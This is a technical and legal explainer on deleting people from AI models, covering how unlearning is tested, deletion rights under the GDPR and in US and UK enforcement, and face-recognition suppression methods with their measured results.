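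The same problem may affect a result that Sun and colleagues do rely on. On the smallest Qwen model, the MMUN methods reduced attribute and identity access but raised binding from 42.5 per cent to between 70 and 92.5 per cent. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that reducing one privacy risk can increase another. But binding also rose for the people who were not deleted, from 34 per cent to between 54 and 74 per cent, as one would expect if the model had become more likely to answer "yes" in general. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model are harder to explain this way. After MMUN was applied to the language part, the binding score rose from 65 to 77.5 per cent for the deleted people, a difference of five questions out of 40, and fell from 52 to 30 per cent for the others.

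Adding pairs that belong to different people would show whether the model distinguishes matching pairs from mismatched ones. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 17 of 40 matching pairs and none of 40 mismatched pairs before unlearning, then to 34 of each afterwards. Its binding score would double from 42.5 to 85 per cent, even though it no longer distinguished the two kinds of pair.

### What a sound check needs

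In a sound attribute check, the tester asks the same questions of the unlearned model and of a model that never trained on the person, preferably several such models, since retrained models vary. For IDUnlearn-Bench, this would mean fine-tuning the comparison models on only the 55 retained people.

The tester also needs comparable people who were in neither model's training data. Unlearning can change a model's general habits, such as how often it says "yes", and these changes affect its answers about everyone. If $a_U$ is the unlearned model's accuracy and $a_R$ is the retrained model's, the tester can calculate

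$$\text{excess} = \big[a_U(\text{deleted}) - a_U(\text{unseen})\big] - \big[a_R(\text{deleted}) - a_R(\text{unseen})\big]$$

Suppose the unlearned model answers 30 per cent of questions about deleted people correctly and 22 per cent about unseen people, while the retrained model scores 24 and 21 per cent. The gaps are 8 and 3 points, so the excess is 5 points. Subtracting the scores for unseen people removes changes that affect everyone equally. Subtracting the retrained model's gap allows for the chance that the deleted people were slightly easier to guess about anyway.

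The choice of questions matters as much as the comparison. If the woman is married, like 80 per cent of similar people, even a model that had kept her whole record could beat a guess by at most 20 percentage points. A model without her record would almost never produce her ID number, so one correct answer would be strong evidence that it had learned the number from somewhere. A name can be used in the same way, as in the identity attack on CLIP. The tester still has to check that the answer isn't visible in the question, for instance on a document in the picture, and that no copy of it remains in the retain set.

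A wrong answer is weaker evidence, because another question might have retrieved the attribute. On the smallest Qwen model after MMUN on the language part, the deleted person's name retrieved 25 per cent of the attributes that the trained model had known, a fingerprint retrieved 41 per cent and a face 55 per cent. At least one of the three worked for 71 per cent of the attributes. Trying more kinds of input also gives a model more chances to guess correctly, so the tester has to allow the retrained models the same number of attempts.

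## What do deletion rights ask for?

A company could respond to the woman's request by erasing her forty photographs, by removing their influence from its model, or by making its system stop identifying her. Tests can help show which of these it has done, but not which the law requires. European and American rules clearly cover stored photographs in many cases. They sometimes apply to the model too, and they address identification mainly by limiting how companies may use face recognition.

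### What European law covers

The main European law is the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). Article 4(1) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The woman's photographs meet this definition even if the company never learns her name. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, interprets identifying someone as distinguishing them from others in a way that allows them to be treated differently. In an example from the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), only one person on a street is both wearing a black suit and walking a dog, so that description identifies them. A face template usually identifies a person far more reliably than a description like this.

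Article 9 adds a stricter rule for biometric data. A photograph of a face becomes biometric data only when software processes it in a way that allows or confirms unique identification, as a face matcher does when it computes a template. Companies may not process biometric data to identify someone uniquely unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Another exception covers data that the person has clearly made public, but the EU's highest court requires that the person meant to do so and took a clear step, so a friend's upload would not be enough.

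Article 17 gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but only on certain grounds. The woman could use it if she withdrew her consent and the company had no other legal basis, if she objected and the company had no overriding reason to continue, or if the company had used her photographs unlawfully. The right has exceptions for freedom of expression, legal claims and some research.

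The article does not mention trained models. Unlearning researchers often assume that it covers them, but Bogen and colleagues point out that this is still in dispute. They also think it would be extreme to read the article as requiring an entire model to be deleted because one person asked, since the model learned from thousands of other people too.

### When a model contains personal data

If a model contains personal data about the woman, her right to erasure can extend to it. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to it. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects the idea that every model trained on personal data is anonymous and tells national authorities to decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person whose data went into training:

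- Someone extracts personal data about that person directly from the model.
- Someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

Authorities have to consider any method that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given its cost and the available technology. A model that anyone can download may therefore need to withstand more attacks than one that only a few employees can use.

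The test protects each person individually, so an attack's average score is weak evidence of anonymity. A company could wrongly conclude that its model was anonymous if it ran only an attack that applies one rule to all images, and not one tailored to each image, such as LiRA. The EDPB also warns that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks the company tried.

Under the draft guidelines, an attack is effective only if it is accurate enough for someone to distinguish people and treat them differently. In one example, an attacker infers the salaries of a company's employees but gets only one right and cannot tell which. The EDPB does not count this as effective. Membership inference against a large face matcher can have a similar weakness, since most of the people it flags may not have been in the training data. An authority might therefore decide that this attack alone does not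 make the matcher personal data, although a better attack could change that decision.

The EDPB says that a model designed to supply personal data from its training set, such as a speech generator tuned to mimic one person's voice, cannot be anonymous. A classifier with an output for the woman's name would probably count as such a model. A face matcher has no output for her once developers discard its classification head, so an authority would have to examine it more closely.

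### Facts inferred from other people's data

Many models can be used to infer things about people who were not in their training data. The draft guidelines give a way to tell whether an inference about someone depends on that person's own records. Suppose someone processes a dataset that includes John Smith, then repeats the process on a copy without his records. If an inference about him works equally well both times, it comes from data about the population rather than from his own.

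When the process is model training, the second result is the retrained reference. The draft guidelines and the technical definition of unlearning therefore use the same comparison, although the guidelines set no value for ε and do not specify how many models to train. If a model trained without p0's records predicts p0's health equally well, the prediction does not show that the original model contains p0's data. CLIP's ability to name celebrities, however, is evidence that it contains their data, because it could rarely name those whose named photographs were left out of its training data.

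The guidelines concern anonymity and do not interpret the right to erasure, so applying their test to a deletion request extends it beyond what they cover. They are still a draft, and the EDPB took comments on them until 30 October 2026.

A model can contain none of a person's data and still produce personal data about them. The guidelines describe a bank that uses anonymous loan records to infer that a new applicant is likely to default. The records remain anonymous, but the inference is personal data about the applicant. p0 could likewise object to a company that stores or uses a guess about p0's health, even if p0 has no claim on the model that made it. Similarly, a company that runs a new photograph of the woman through a retrained matcher to identify her is processing her biometric data again, so it needs an exception under Article 9, regardless of whose photographs trained the matcher.

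### Proposed changes to the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new paragraph for Article 4(1) in its Digital Omnibus package. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, information would have counted as personal for an organisation only if that organisation could identify someone from it by means it was likely to use. A company with a collection of unnamed faces might have used this to argue that it held no personal data. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected that the change would narrow the definition of personal data further than the courts had.

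The definition has not changed. A draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, removed the new paragraph in February 2026, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council's position of October 2026 also keeps the existing definition. The package is not yet law, and KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) gives around February 2027 as the date for the European Parliament's position.

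Existing case law is already partly in line with what the Commission wanted. The EDPB accepts that the same information can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another that has no realistic way of identifying anyone.

Another part of the Council's position could matter more to the woman because it would write into the GDPR that companies may develop AI on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. Companies often rely on this basis already, though its use for AI training has been disputed. If a company had not asked for her consent, she could not withdraw it and would have to base her request on an objection or on some unlawful use of her data.

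### Orders to delete models

Authorities can go further than a person's own request. The EDPB says that they may order a company that trained a model unlawfully to erase part of the dataset or, if that is not possible, the whole dataset or the model. The order must be proportionate, and the authority may consider whether retraining would be enough. Authorities can act against unlawful training even if the finished model is anonymous.

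The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has already ordered companies to delete models. Its 2021 order *In the Matter of Everalbum* concerned a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had used millions of faces from users' photographs to develop face recognition software, and had kept the pictures of people who closed their accounts after promising to delete them. The order required the company to delete:

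- the photographs and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts;
- face embeddings made from the photographs of users who had not given express consent;
- any models or algorithms developed wholly or partly with users' biometric information.

The last requirement avoids most of the difficulties of checking unlearning, because nobody has to measure how much a user's photographs still influence a model that no longer exists. But the order did not guarantee that users would become unrecognisable. Everalbum could train a new matcher on photographs it was entitled to use, and that matcher would probably still link two pictures of a former user.

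In December 2023, the FTC reached a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of face recognition. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's stores had used the technology to look for suspected shoplifters and had wrongly accused customers. The settlement required the company to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. It also banned the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The ban applies even if the company buys a matcher trained entirely on someone else's photographs.

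These orders resolve cases that the FTC brings against companies. They do not give the woman a right to demand that a company delete its model.

### California's rule on AI systems

A 2024 amendment to California's general privacy law, Assembly Bill 1008, took effect in January 2025. It states that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". A company in California therefore can't reject a deletion request merely because a model consists of numbers rather than photographs.

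The amendment does not specify how a company should delete information from a model. The company could retrain the model, use approximate unlearning or perhaps only filter the outputs, with very different results. The phrase "capable of outputting" seems to fit best with a test of what the system reveals. A filter might pass such a test even if the photographs still influenced the model.

The right to delete is also narrower than the definition of personal information, because it covers only what a business collected *from* the person making the request. Photographs that the woman uploaded to the company's app qualify, but any that the company copied from a friend's web page may not. A guess about her health based only on other people's records was not collected from her, even if the system that makes the guess can output personal information.

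### Three remedies in the Clearview case

Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from the web, computed a template for each face and let customers such as police forces search its database. In May 2022 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined the company more than £7.5 million under the UK's version of the GDPR. The ICO also ordered Clearview to delete UK residents' data from the database, stop collecting more, and stop trying to match photographs of UK residents against the database. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the ICO had no jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025 and sent the case back.

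Each part of such an order would do something different for the woman.

| Remedy | What it would achieve | What could still happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete her gallery entries | Searches no longer return her stored photographs | The company collects her pictures again, or the matcher links two new ones |
| Delete her training photographs and retrain | Those photographs no longer influence the matcher | The new matcher finds her in a gallery |
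| Stop matching her face | The service no longer identifies her | Her photographs and their influence remain |

The ICO's order covered the gallery and future matching. Erasing records from a database does not change a matcher's parameters, so removing the influence of any UK photographs used in training would take a further step, such as deleting the model, as the Everalbum order required. Without the ban on new collection, a search company could delete the woman's pictures and then copy them again from the same web page.

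A ban on matching is hard to limit to one group of people. A photograph seldom shows where someone lives, so the company would need some other way to recognise UK residents. It could keep templates of their faces, for example, but it was told to delete those.

### Control over data or protection from identification

One view is that deletion lets people control their own data. On this view, the company wronged the woman by using her photographs, and it puts this right by removing them and their influence. It may keep what it learned from other people, some of whom may have agreed to take part. The right check is to search the training data, backups and gallery for her pictures, then compare the model with several models retrained without them. If it recognises her about as well as they do, the recognition gives her no reason to complain about the deletion.

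Someone hiding from a violent former partner would have good reason to reject that result. Being identified harms her regardless of whose pictures trained the matcher. Data protection law is supposed to protect people, and Article 9 restricts biometric processing because it can identify them. On this view, the right test is to search the live system with new photographs of her, which doesn't require a retrained reference.

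Article 17 fits the first view better, because it gives a right to erase data and its grounds mostly concern whether the company has a good reason to hold them. The EDPB also lists techniques that "remove or suppress" personal data after training among measures that go beyond legal requirements. Protection from identification comes more from Article 9, the right to object and orders like the ICO's, which can stop a company from processing a face. A person who fears being identified therefore has reason to ask the company both to erase her photographs and to stop searching for her face.

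## Can a model be made to stop recognising someone?

A company could try to alter the matcher itself, rather than filter out matches to the woman, so that two photographs of her no longer get similar embeddings. Retraining without her photographs is usually not enough, so the company has to train the matcher specifically to fail on her, which Öztürk and colleagues call "adversarial forgetting". This training requires some photographs of her, so if the company has already erased all forty, she would have to supply new ones.

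The goal covers only photographs taken on separate occasions. Simple tracking software can link two frames from the same burst without recognising a face, and a network will almost inevitably give them similar embeddings. If two images are a distance d apart and their unit-length embeddings are at most L times d apart, the cosine similarity of the embeddings is at least $1 - L^2d^2/2$. For near-copies d is tiny, so the similarity stays close to 1 unless training makes L very large.

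### Weak and strong forgetting

In weak forgetting, every pair of the woman's photographs from separate occasions scores below the match threshold. In strong forgetting, these pairs also have the same range of scores as pairs showing two unrelated people.

Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and pairs of photographs of different people usually score between −0.1 and 0.1. If training lowers the scores for pairs of the woman's photographs from about 0.6 to about 0.2, the system stops matching them, which is weak forgetting. But pairs of different people rarely score 0.2, so anyone who can see the scores could link her photographs by looking for pairs just under the threshold. Under strong forgetting, her pairs would also score between −0.1 and 0.1, so the scores would not distinguish them from pairs of different people.

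To measure how close a method comes to strong forgetting, Öztürk and colleagues calculate the average amount the forgotten people's scores would have to shift to look like strangers' scores. Before any alteration, this distance was 0.48.

### Pushing photographs apart

Zakharov proposed a loss that spreads a person's embeddings out, called dispersion:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{disp}} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(a,b)\in P}\max\big(0,\; m + f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b)\big)$$

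P is the set of pairs of photographs that show the same forgotten person, and $f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b)$ is the cosine similarity of a pair. With a margin m of 0.2, a pair adds to the loss until its similarity falls to −0.2. The woman's photographs with embeddings (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) have a similarity of 0.96, so the loss is 1.16. If training changes the second embedding to (−0.6, 0.8, 0), the similarity is 0 and the loss falls to 0.2.

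The embeddings of many photographs cannot all point sharply away from one another. The average similarity between pairs of n embeddings cannot be lower than −1/(n − 1), which is about −0.03 for forty photographs. Some pairs can also be very similar even when the average is low. Suppose two of four photographs have the embedding (1, 0, 0) and the other two have (−1, 0, 0). The average over the six pairs is −0.33, but each photograph has the same embedding as one of the others.

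Dispersion discourages this arrangement, because the two matching pairs cost 1.2 each and the opposite pairs earn nothing to offset them. The loss is 0.4, while four embeddings pointing to the corners of a tetrahedron would have a loss of zero. A second version, hard dispersion, counts only each photograph's most similar partner:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{a}\max\big(0,\; m + \max_{b} f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b)\big)$$

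N is the number of photographs, and b indexes the other photographs of the same person. In the two-clump arrangement, this loss is 1.2, three times as high.

Zakharov tested these losses on celebrities from the CelebA collection, ten at a time, using about 15 photographs of each person to alter the model and another 15 to test it. The older method of training on random labels reduced accuracy at naming the ten people from 98 per cent to zero. But their embeddings clustered as tightly as before, and in a search of a gallery with 75,000 distractor images, the top result still showed the right person for 98 per cent of photographs, the same share as before the alteration.

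Hard dispersion broke up the clusters, reducing the average similarity within them from 0.62 to 0.09. Mean average precision, which is 100 when all of a person's photographs rank above everyone else's, fell from 88.4 to 11.5. The top result was still the right person for 56 per cent of photographs. Zakharov attributes this partly to near-copies in the collection. The search also had no threshold, so the top result was right if just one photograph of the person was slightly more similar than everyone else's. Some people were much harder to forget than others, and the number of photographs did not explain the difference.

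### Giving each photograph its own direction

Öztürk and colleagues proposed choosing a separate target direction for every photograph before training starts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\big(1 - f(x_i)\cdot U_i\big)$$

$U_i$ is the target for photograph i. If the woman's two photographs have the targets (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), each starts with a similarity of 0.8 to its target and a loss of 0.2. When both reach their targets, the loss is zero and the similarity between the two photographs is also zero, about the same as for photographs of two strangers. A third photograph could have the target (0, 0, 1).

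In three dimensions, a fourth target could not be at right angles to the other three. Real embeddings have 512 dimensions, which allow at most 512 such targets. The experiment used tens of thousands of photographs, so its targets could only be nearly at right angles. But two random directions in 512 dimensions are usually close to a right angle, with a similarity within 0.1 of zero. For each target, the researchers chose the random candidate least similar to the targets already chosen and to the directions of the people in the training set.

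They also tried a version with trainable targets. It treats each photograph as a separate person in the CosFace classification head, and training moves the targets along with the embeddings.

### How well the methods work

Öztürk and colleagues compared seven suppression methods on 1,000 people whom the matcher had never trained on, as if a company had already retrained it without them. They altered the matcher using 80 per cent of each person's photographs and kept the other 20 per cent for testing. Meanwhile, they continued ordinary training on the original 100,000 people to preserve the matcher's accuracy on everyone else. This took 40 epochs, as many as the original training, so this kind of suppression is not a quick substitute for retraining.

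Besides dispersion and targets, they tested the error-raising method NegGrad+, centroid push and CURE. Centroid push moves each embedding away from the person's average embedding. CURE (Shivam, Najafzadeh and colleagues, *CURE*, 2025) was designed for collections without identity labels. It groups similar embeddings and pushes each forgotten photograph's embedding towards the group furthest from its own.

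The table gives percentages at a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000. The first two columns of figures are true-match rates for forgotten people, so lower is better. The last two show how many photographs of other people the system correctly identified in a search, so higher is better.

| Method | Forgotten people, photographs used in the alteration | Forgotten people, new photographs | Others in the training set, identified | Others outside it, identified |
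| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original matcher) | 91.2 | 91.2 | 90.2 | 74.4 |
| NegGrad+ | 99.8 | 82.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| CURE | 35.1 | 25.6 | 13.7 | 14.5 |
| Centroid push | 42.3 | 48.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Dispersion | 16.5 | 21.6 | 94.6 | 62.2 |
| Hard dispersion | 9.7 | 12.8 | 93.3 | 64.9 |
| Trainable targets | 0.1 | 23.2 | 95.1 | 68.3 |
| Fixed targets | 0.0 | 10.6 | 69.4 | 55.3 |

Fixed targets eliminated matches between photographs used to alter the model and reduced the distance from strangers' scores from 0.48 to 0.006. No other method came so close to strong forgetting. The match rate was 0.5 per cent when one photograph in a pair was new and 10.6 per cent when both were. With two new photographs, the distance also rose to 0.11, so the result was only weak forgetting. Hard dispersion worked about equally well on used and new photographs, but the distance was about 0.10 for both.

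New photographs matter most to the woman, and hard dispersion and fixed targets perform almost equally well on them. Both methods depend on the matcher using a strict threshold. At a looser threshold, with a false-match rate of 1 in 100, the matcher still accepted 33 per cent of pairs of new photographs after hard dispersion and 38 per cent after fixed targets.

Suppression worked better in searches, which use a much stricter threshold. With gallery templates built from the new photographs, the original matcher identified 67.6 per cent of photographs of the forgotten people. After either hard dispersion or fixed targets, the matcher identified about 2 per cent.

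NegGrad+ made the photographs it trained on easier to match, possibly because it pushes all of a person's photographs away from a single direction but does nothing to stop them from ending up in the same place. CURE's poor results could partly reflect the settings, because Öztürk and colleagues gave every method the same length of training instead of using the schedules its designers had published.

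### What other people lose

The alteration had little effect on how well the model matched other people in one-to-one comparisons. With fixed targets, the true-match rate fell from 100.0 to 98.5 per cent for people in the training set and from 98.8 to 95.2 per cent for people outside it. With hard dispersion, the rate for people outside the training set was 98.0 per cent.

Search results worsened more, and centroid push had the most extreme effect because the forgotten people's templates stayed in the gallery and scored highly against many different strangers. The threshold needed to limit wrong names to 1 in 10,000 searches was so high that the system identified nobody.

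After hard dispersion, the matcher identified people in the training set slightly more often, but its identification rate for people outside the training set fell from 74.4 to 64.9 per cent. The fall is more relevant to a company, because its customers are mostly people its matcher never trained on. Some of the fall might come from the extra training itself. The study does not include a matcher trained for another 40 epochs with nobody to forget, which would show whether it did.

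Using fixed targets to forget more people made the matcher worse at recognising others. With 5,000 people forgotten, it identified 44.7 per cent of photographs of others in its training set, down from 90.0 per cent, and 29.5 per cent of photographs of people outside it, down from 74.1 per cent. The figures were higher with hard dispersion, at 91.2 and 58.0 per cent.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the type of network. On the larger of two vision transformers, forgetting 1,000 people with fixed targets lowered identification only from 100.0 to 98.2 per cent for people in the training set, and from 70.2 to 69.9 per cent for those outside it. Hard dispersion lowered identification more on that network, to 87.5 and 59.7 per cent. Öztürk and colleagues did not test forgetting 5,000 people on the transformers.

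### How the effect can be undone or detected

Averaging the embeddings of several photographs restores some of the recognition. Suppose the altered matcher gives the woman's photographs embeddings with a similarity of only 0.1 to one another. Each embedding is mostly noise specific to that photograph, plus a small part that they all share. Averaging twenty of them cancels most of the noise and keeps the shared part. A new photograph of her then has a similarity of 0.26 to the average, compared with 0.1 to each of the twenty.

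Öztürk and colleagues tested this by averaging the embeddings of the photographs used for each forgotten person and comparing the average with a new photograph. At a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000, using averages instead of single photographs raised the share of matches from 12 to 95 per cent with trainable targets and from 1 to 27 per cent with fixed targets.

To compute such an average, someone must already know which photographs show the same person. The altered matcher can no longer be used to group the woman's photographs, but an old gallery may have them grouped already. If the company still has a folder of photographs under her name, it can run them through the altered matcher and build a template that matches her again. So besides altering the matcher, the company has to delete her old gallery entries and any photographs grouped with them.

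Some methods also make the matcher mistake forgotten people for one another. At a threshold meant to allow 1 false match in 10,000, it accepted 1.2 per cent of pairs of different forgotten people after hard dispersion, 3.6 per cent after dispersion and 26.5 per cent after centroid push. These rates are for photographs used to alter the model, and were lower for new photographs. The two target methods did not have this problem. Someone who asked a company to stop recognising her could reasonably object if its system began to mistake her for another person who had made the same request.

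The alteration also changes the spread of everyone else's scores. Same-person scores for people in the training set originally had a standard deviation of 0.110. Fixed targets raised this to 0.134, while the two dispersion losses and trainable targets lowered it to between 0.087 and 0.095. Someone who knew the original figures could measure the scores again and conclude that the company had altered the matcher, without knowing whom it was meant to stop recognising.

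### Working from a single photograph

All these methods need many photographs of the person, which a company may no longer have. *Unlearning Personal Data from a Single Image* (De Min, Mancini and colleagues, 2025) studies the case of a company that has discarded its whole training set and asks each person who wants to be forgotten for one photograph.

Their models predict ages or facial attributes such as smiling. Their aim is to match a model retrained without the person, which is deletion rather than suppression.

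Their method, MetaUnlearn, prepares for requests while the company still has the data:

1. Pick some people from the training set at random and take one photograph of each.
2. Use a small second network to compute a loss from those photographs, and change the model by one step to reduce it.
3. Check whether the model's errors on those people's other photographs now resemble its errors on people it never trained on.
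4. Adjust the second network to improve the result, restore the model, and repeat with other people.

After the company discards the data, it keeps the second network and uses it when real requests arrive.

MetaUnlearn's gains were small. For 50 people from a collection of celebrity photographs, average precision on facial attributes was 83.8 per cent for the original model and 79.1 per cent for the retrained one. MetaUnlearn reached 82.5 per cent, just over a quarter of the way to the retrained model's score. For five people from MUFAC, the Korean age dataset, it lowered accuracy from 99.3 to 98.5 per cent, compared with 70.0 per cent for retraining. MUFAC's family albums can show the same person as a baby and as a teenager, so one photograph may give little information about the others.

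De Min and colleagues found that forgetting was generally harder when the supplied photograph was less like the person's training photographs. They also found that, among the people the model was meant to keep recognising, accuracy fell most for those who most resembled the people being forgotten, by 2.4 points compared with 1.5 for the least similar. Granting the woman's request might therefore reduce the model's accuracy more for her sister than for a stranger.

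### Forgetting without the original photographs

*Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) describes a model with a separate memory that holds one entry, called a prototype, for each person in the training set. Each prototype is the average of the features the model computes from that person's photographs. When the model processes a new picture, it retrieves a blend of the most similar prototypes and adds this to the picture's features before making a prediction.

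To forget someone, the company deletes their prototype and then briefly trains the model on one supplied photograph and the retain set. The method is "data-absent" only in the sense that the company does not reuse the person's original photographs. It still needs everyone else's, and it must have stored a prototype of the person in advance. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that prototypes are sensitive. A company that adopted the method would keep a summary of every person's face features in case they later asked to be forgotten.

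Handling a request was up to 55 times faster than retraining, not counting the time needed to build the prototypes. How well the model forgot is harder to judge. For five people from MUFAC, its average precision on the deleted photographs fell from 86.2 to 82.0 per cent, while a model retrained without those photographs scored 50.9 per cent. Yet a membership inference attack on the altered model had an AUC of 0.52, close to guessing, so a tester relying on the attack alone would have called the deletion a success.

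The study does not test the memory and the extra training separately, so it cannot show how much deleting the prototype contributes. It also covers only age and attribute prediction, and Fan and colleagues say the results should not be extended to face verification without further tests.

### Redirecting a face generator

Arc2Face is a model that generates new photographs of a person from an ArcFace embedding of their face. To suppress a person, researchers train it to produce someone else's face when given that person's embedding, because making it fail could produce a damaged image.

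Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues, in *PIU*, did this by changing about 4 per cent of the generator's parameters. Arc2Face starts with random noise and removes it in steps, predicting at each step what the noise is. They trained it to respond to the forgotten person's embedding with the prediction

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(a) - \eta\,[\epsilon(f) - \epsilon(a)]$$

where $\epsilon(f)$ and $\epsilon(a)$ are the original generator's predictions for the forgotten person and for the replacement. If η is zero, the generator simply imitates the replacement. A larger η pushes it past the replacement, further from the forgotten person. In a test on ten people, the average similarity of the generated faces to the forgotten person was 0.76 before the change, 0.56 with η at zero and 0.34 with η at 1. At 3 it fell to 0.19, but image quality suffered.

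The choice of replacement also matters. A face very similar to the forgotten person's would change little, and Cancino Estrada and colleagues argue that one too different could distort the images. They chose replacements with a similarity of about 0.2 to the forgotten person. Across 50 people, forgotten one at a time, the similarity between the generated faces and the forgotten person fell from 0.78 to 0.31. For other people, the similarity between the generated faces and the correct person fell only from 0.75 to 0.72.

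*The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One* (Tok, August 2026) tested the choice of replacement. The study used 30 people from CelebA, drawn from the 0.5 per cent whose nearest neighbours were most similar to them. The candidate replacements for each person were the three most similar other people. A small added component, trained separately for each pair of person and replacement, changed the embedding before it reached the generator. Tok then generated up to 24 images per person and checked them with ArcFace. A person counted as cleanly forgotten if none of the images matched that person.

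| Replacement | Average similarity to the forgotten person | People cleanly forgotten | Images that still matched the forgotten person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most similar of the three | 0.87 | 9 of 30 | 51.9% |
| Random choice | 0.55 | 20 of 30 | 25.8% |
| Middle | 0.34 | 28 of 30 | 2.6% |
| Least similar of the three | 0.29 | 30 of 30 | 0.0% |

The better results came with no loss of accuracy for other people, since about 89 per cent of their generated images matched the right person whichever replacement Tok used. With the least similar replacement, the generator still produced recognisable faces, and all 710 images in which the software detected a face matched the replacement. AdaFace, a second face matcher, gave nearly the same results on the same images, with 8 of 30 people cleanly forgotten for the most similar replacement and all 30 for the least similar.

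However, an average similarity of 0.87 between different people is suspiciously high. Some of the "most similar" people may be the same celebrity under a second label, in which case redirecting the generator to them could hardly have worked. Cancino Estrada and colleagues warn of this risk at similarities of 0.4 and above, and Tok does not describe a check for it. If the most similar candidate is excluded, the remaining difference is between 28 and 30 people out of 30. The practical advice holds either way, because a company that automatically picked the nearest face could replace a person with themselves.

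The component that Tok added leaves the generator's parameters unchanged, so anyone who removes the component can generate the forgotten person again. Tok advises against using real people as replacements outside an experiment. Someone who tried to make fake pictures of the woman would get pictures of her replacement instead, so a company should redirect her embedding to an invented face or to someone who has agreed to be the replacement.
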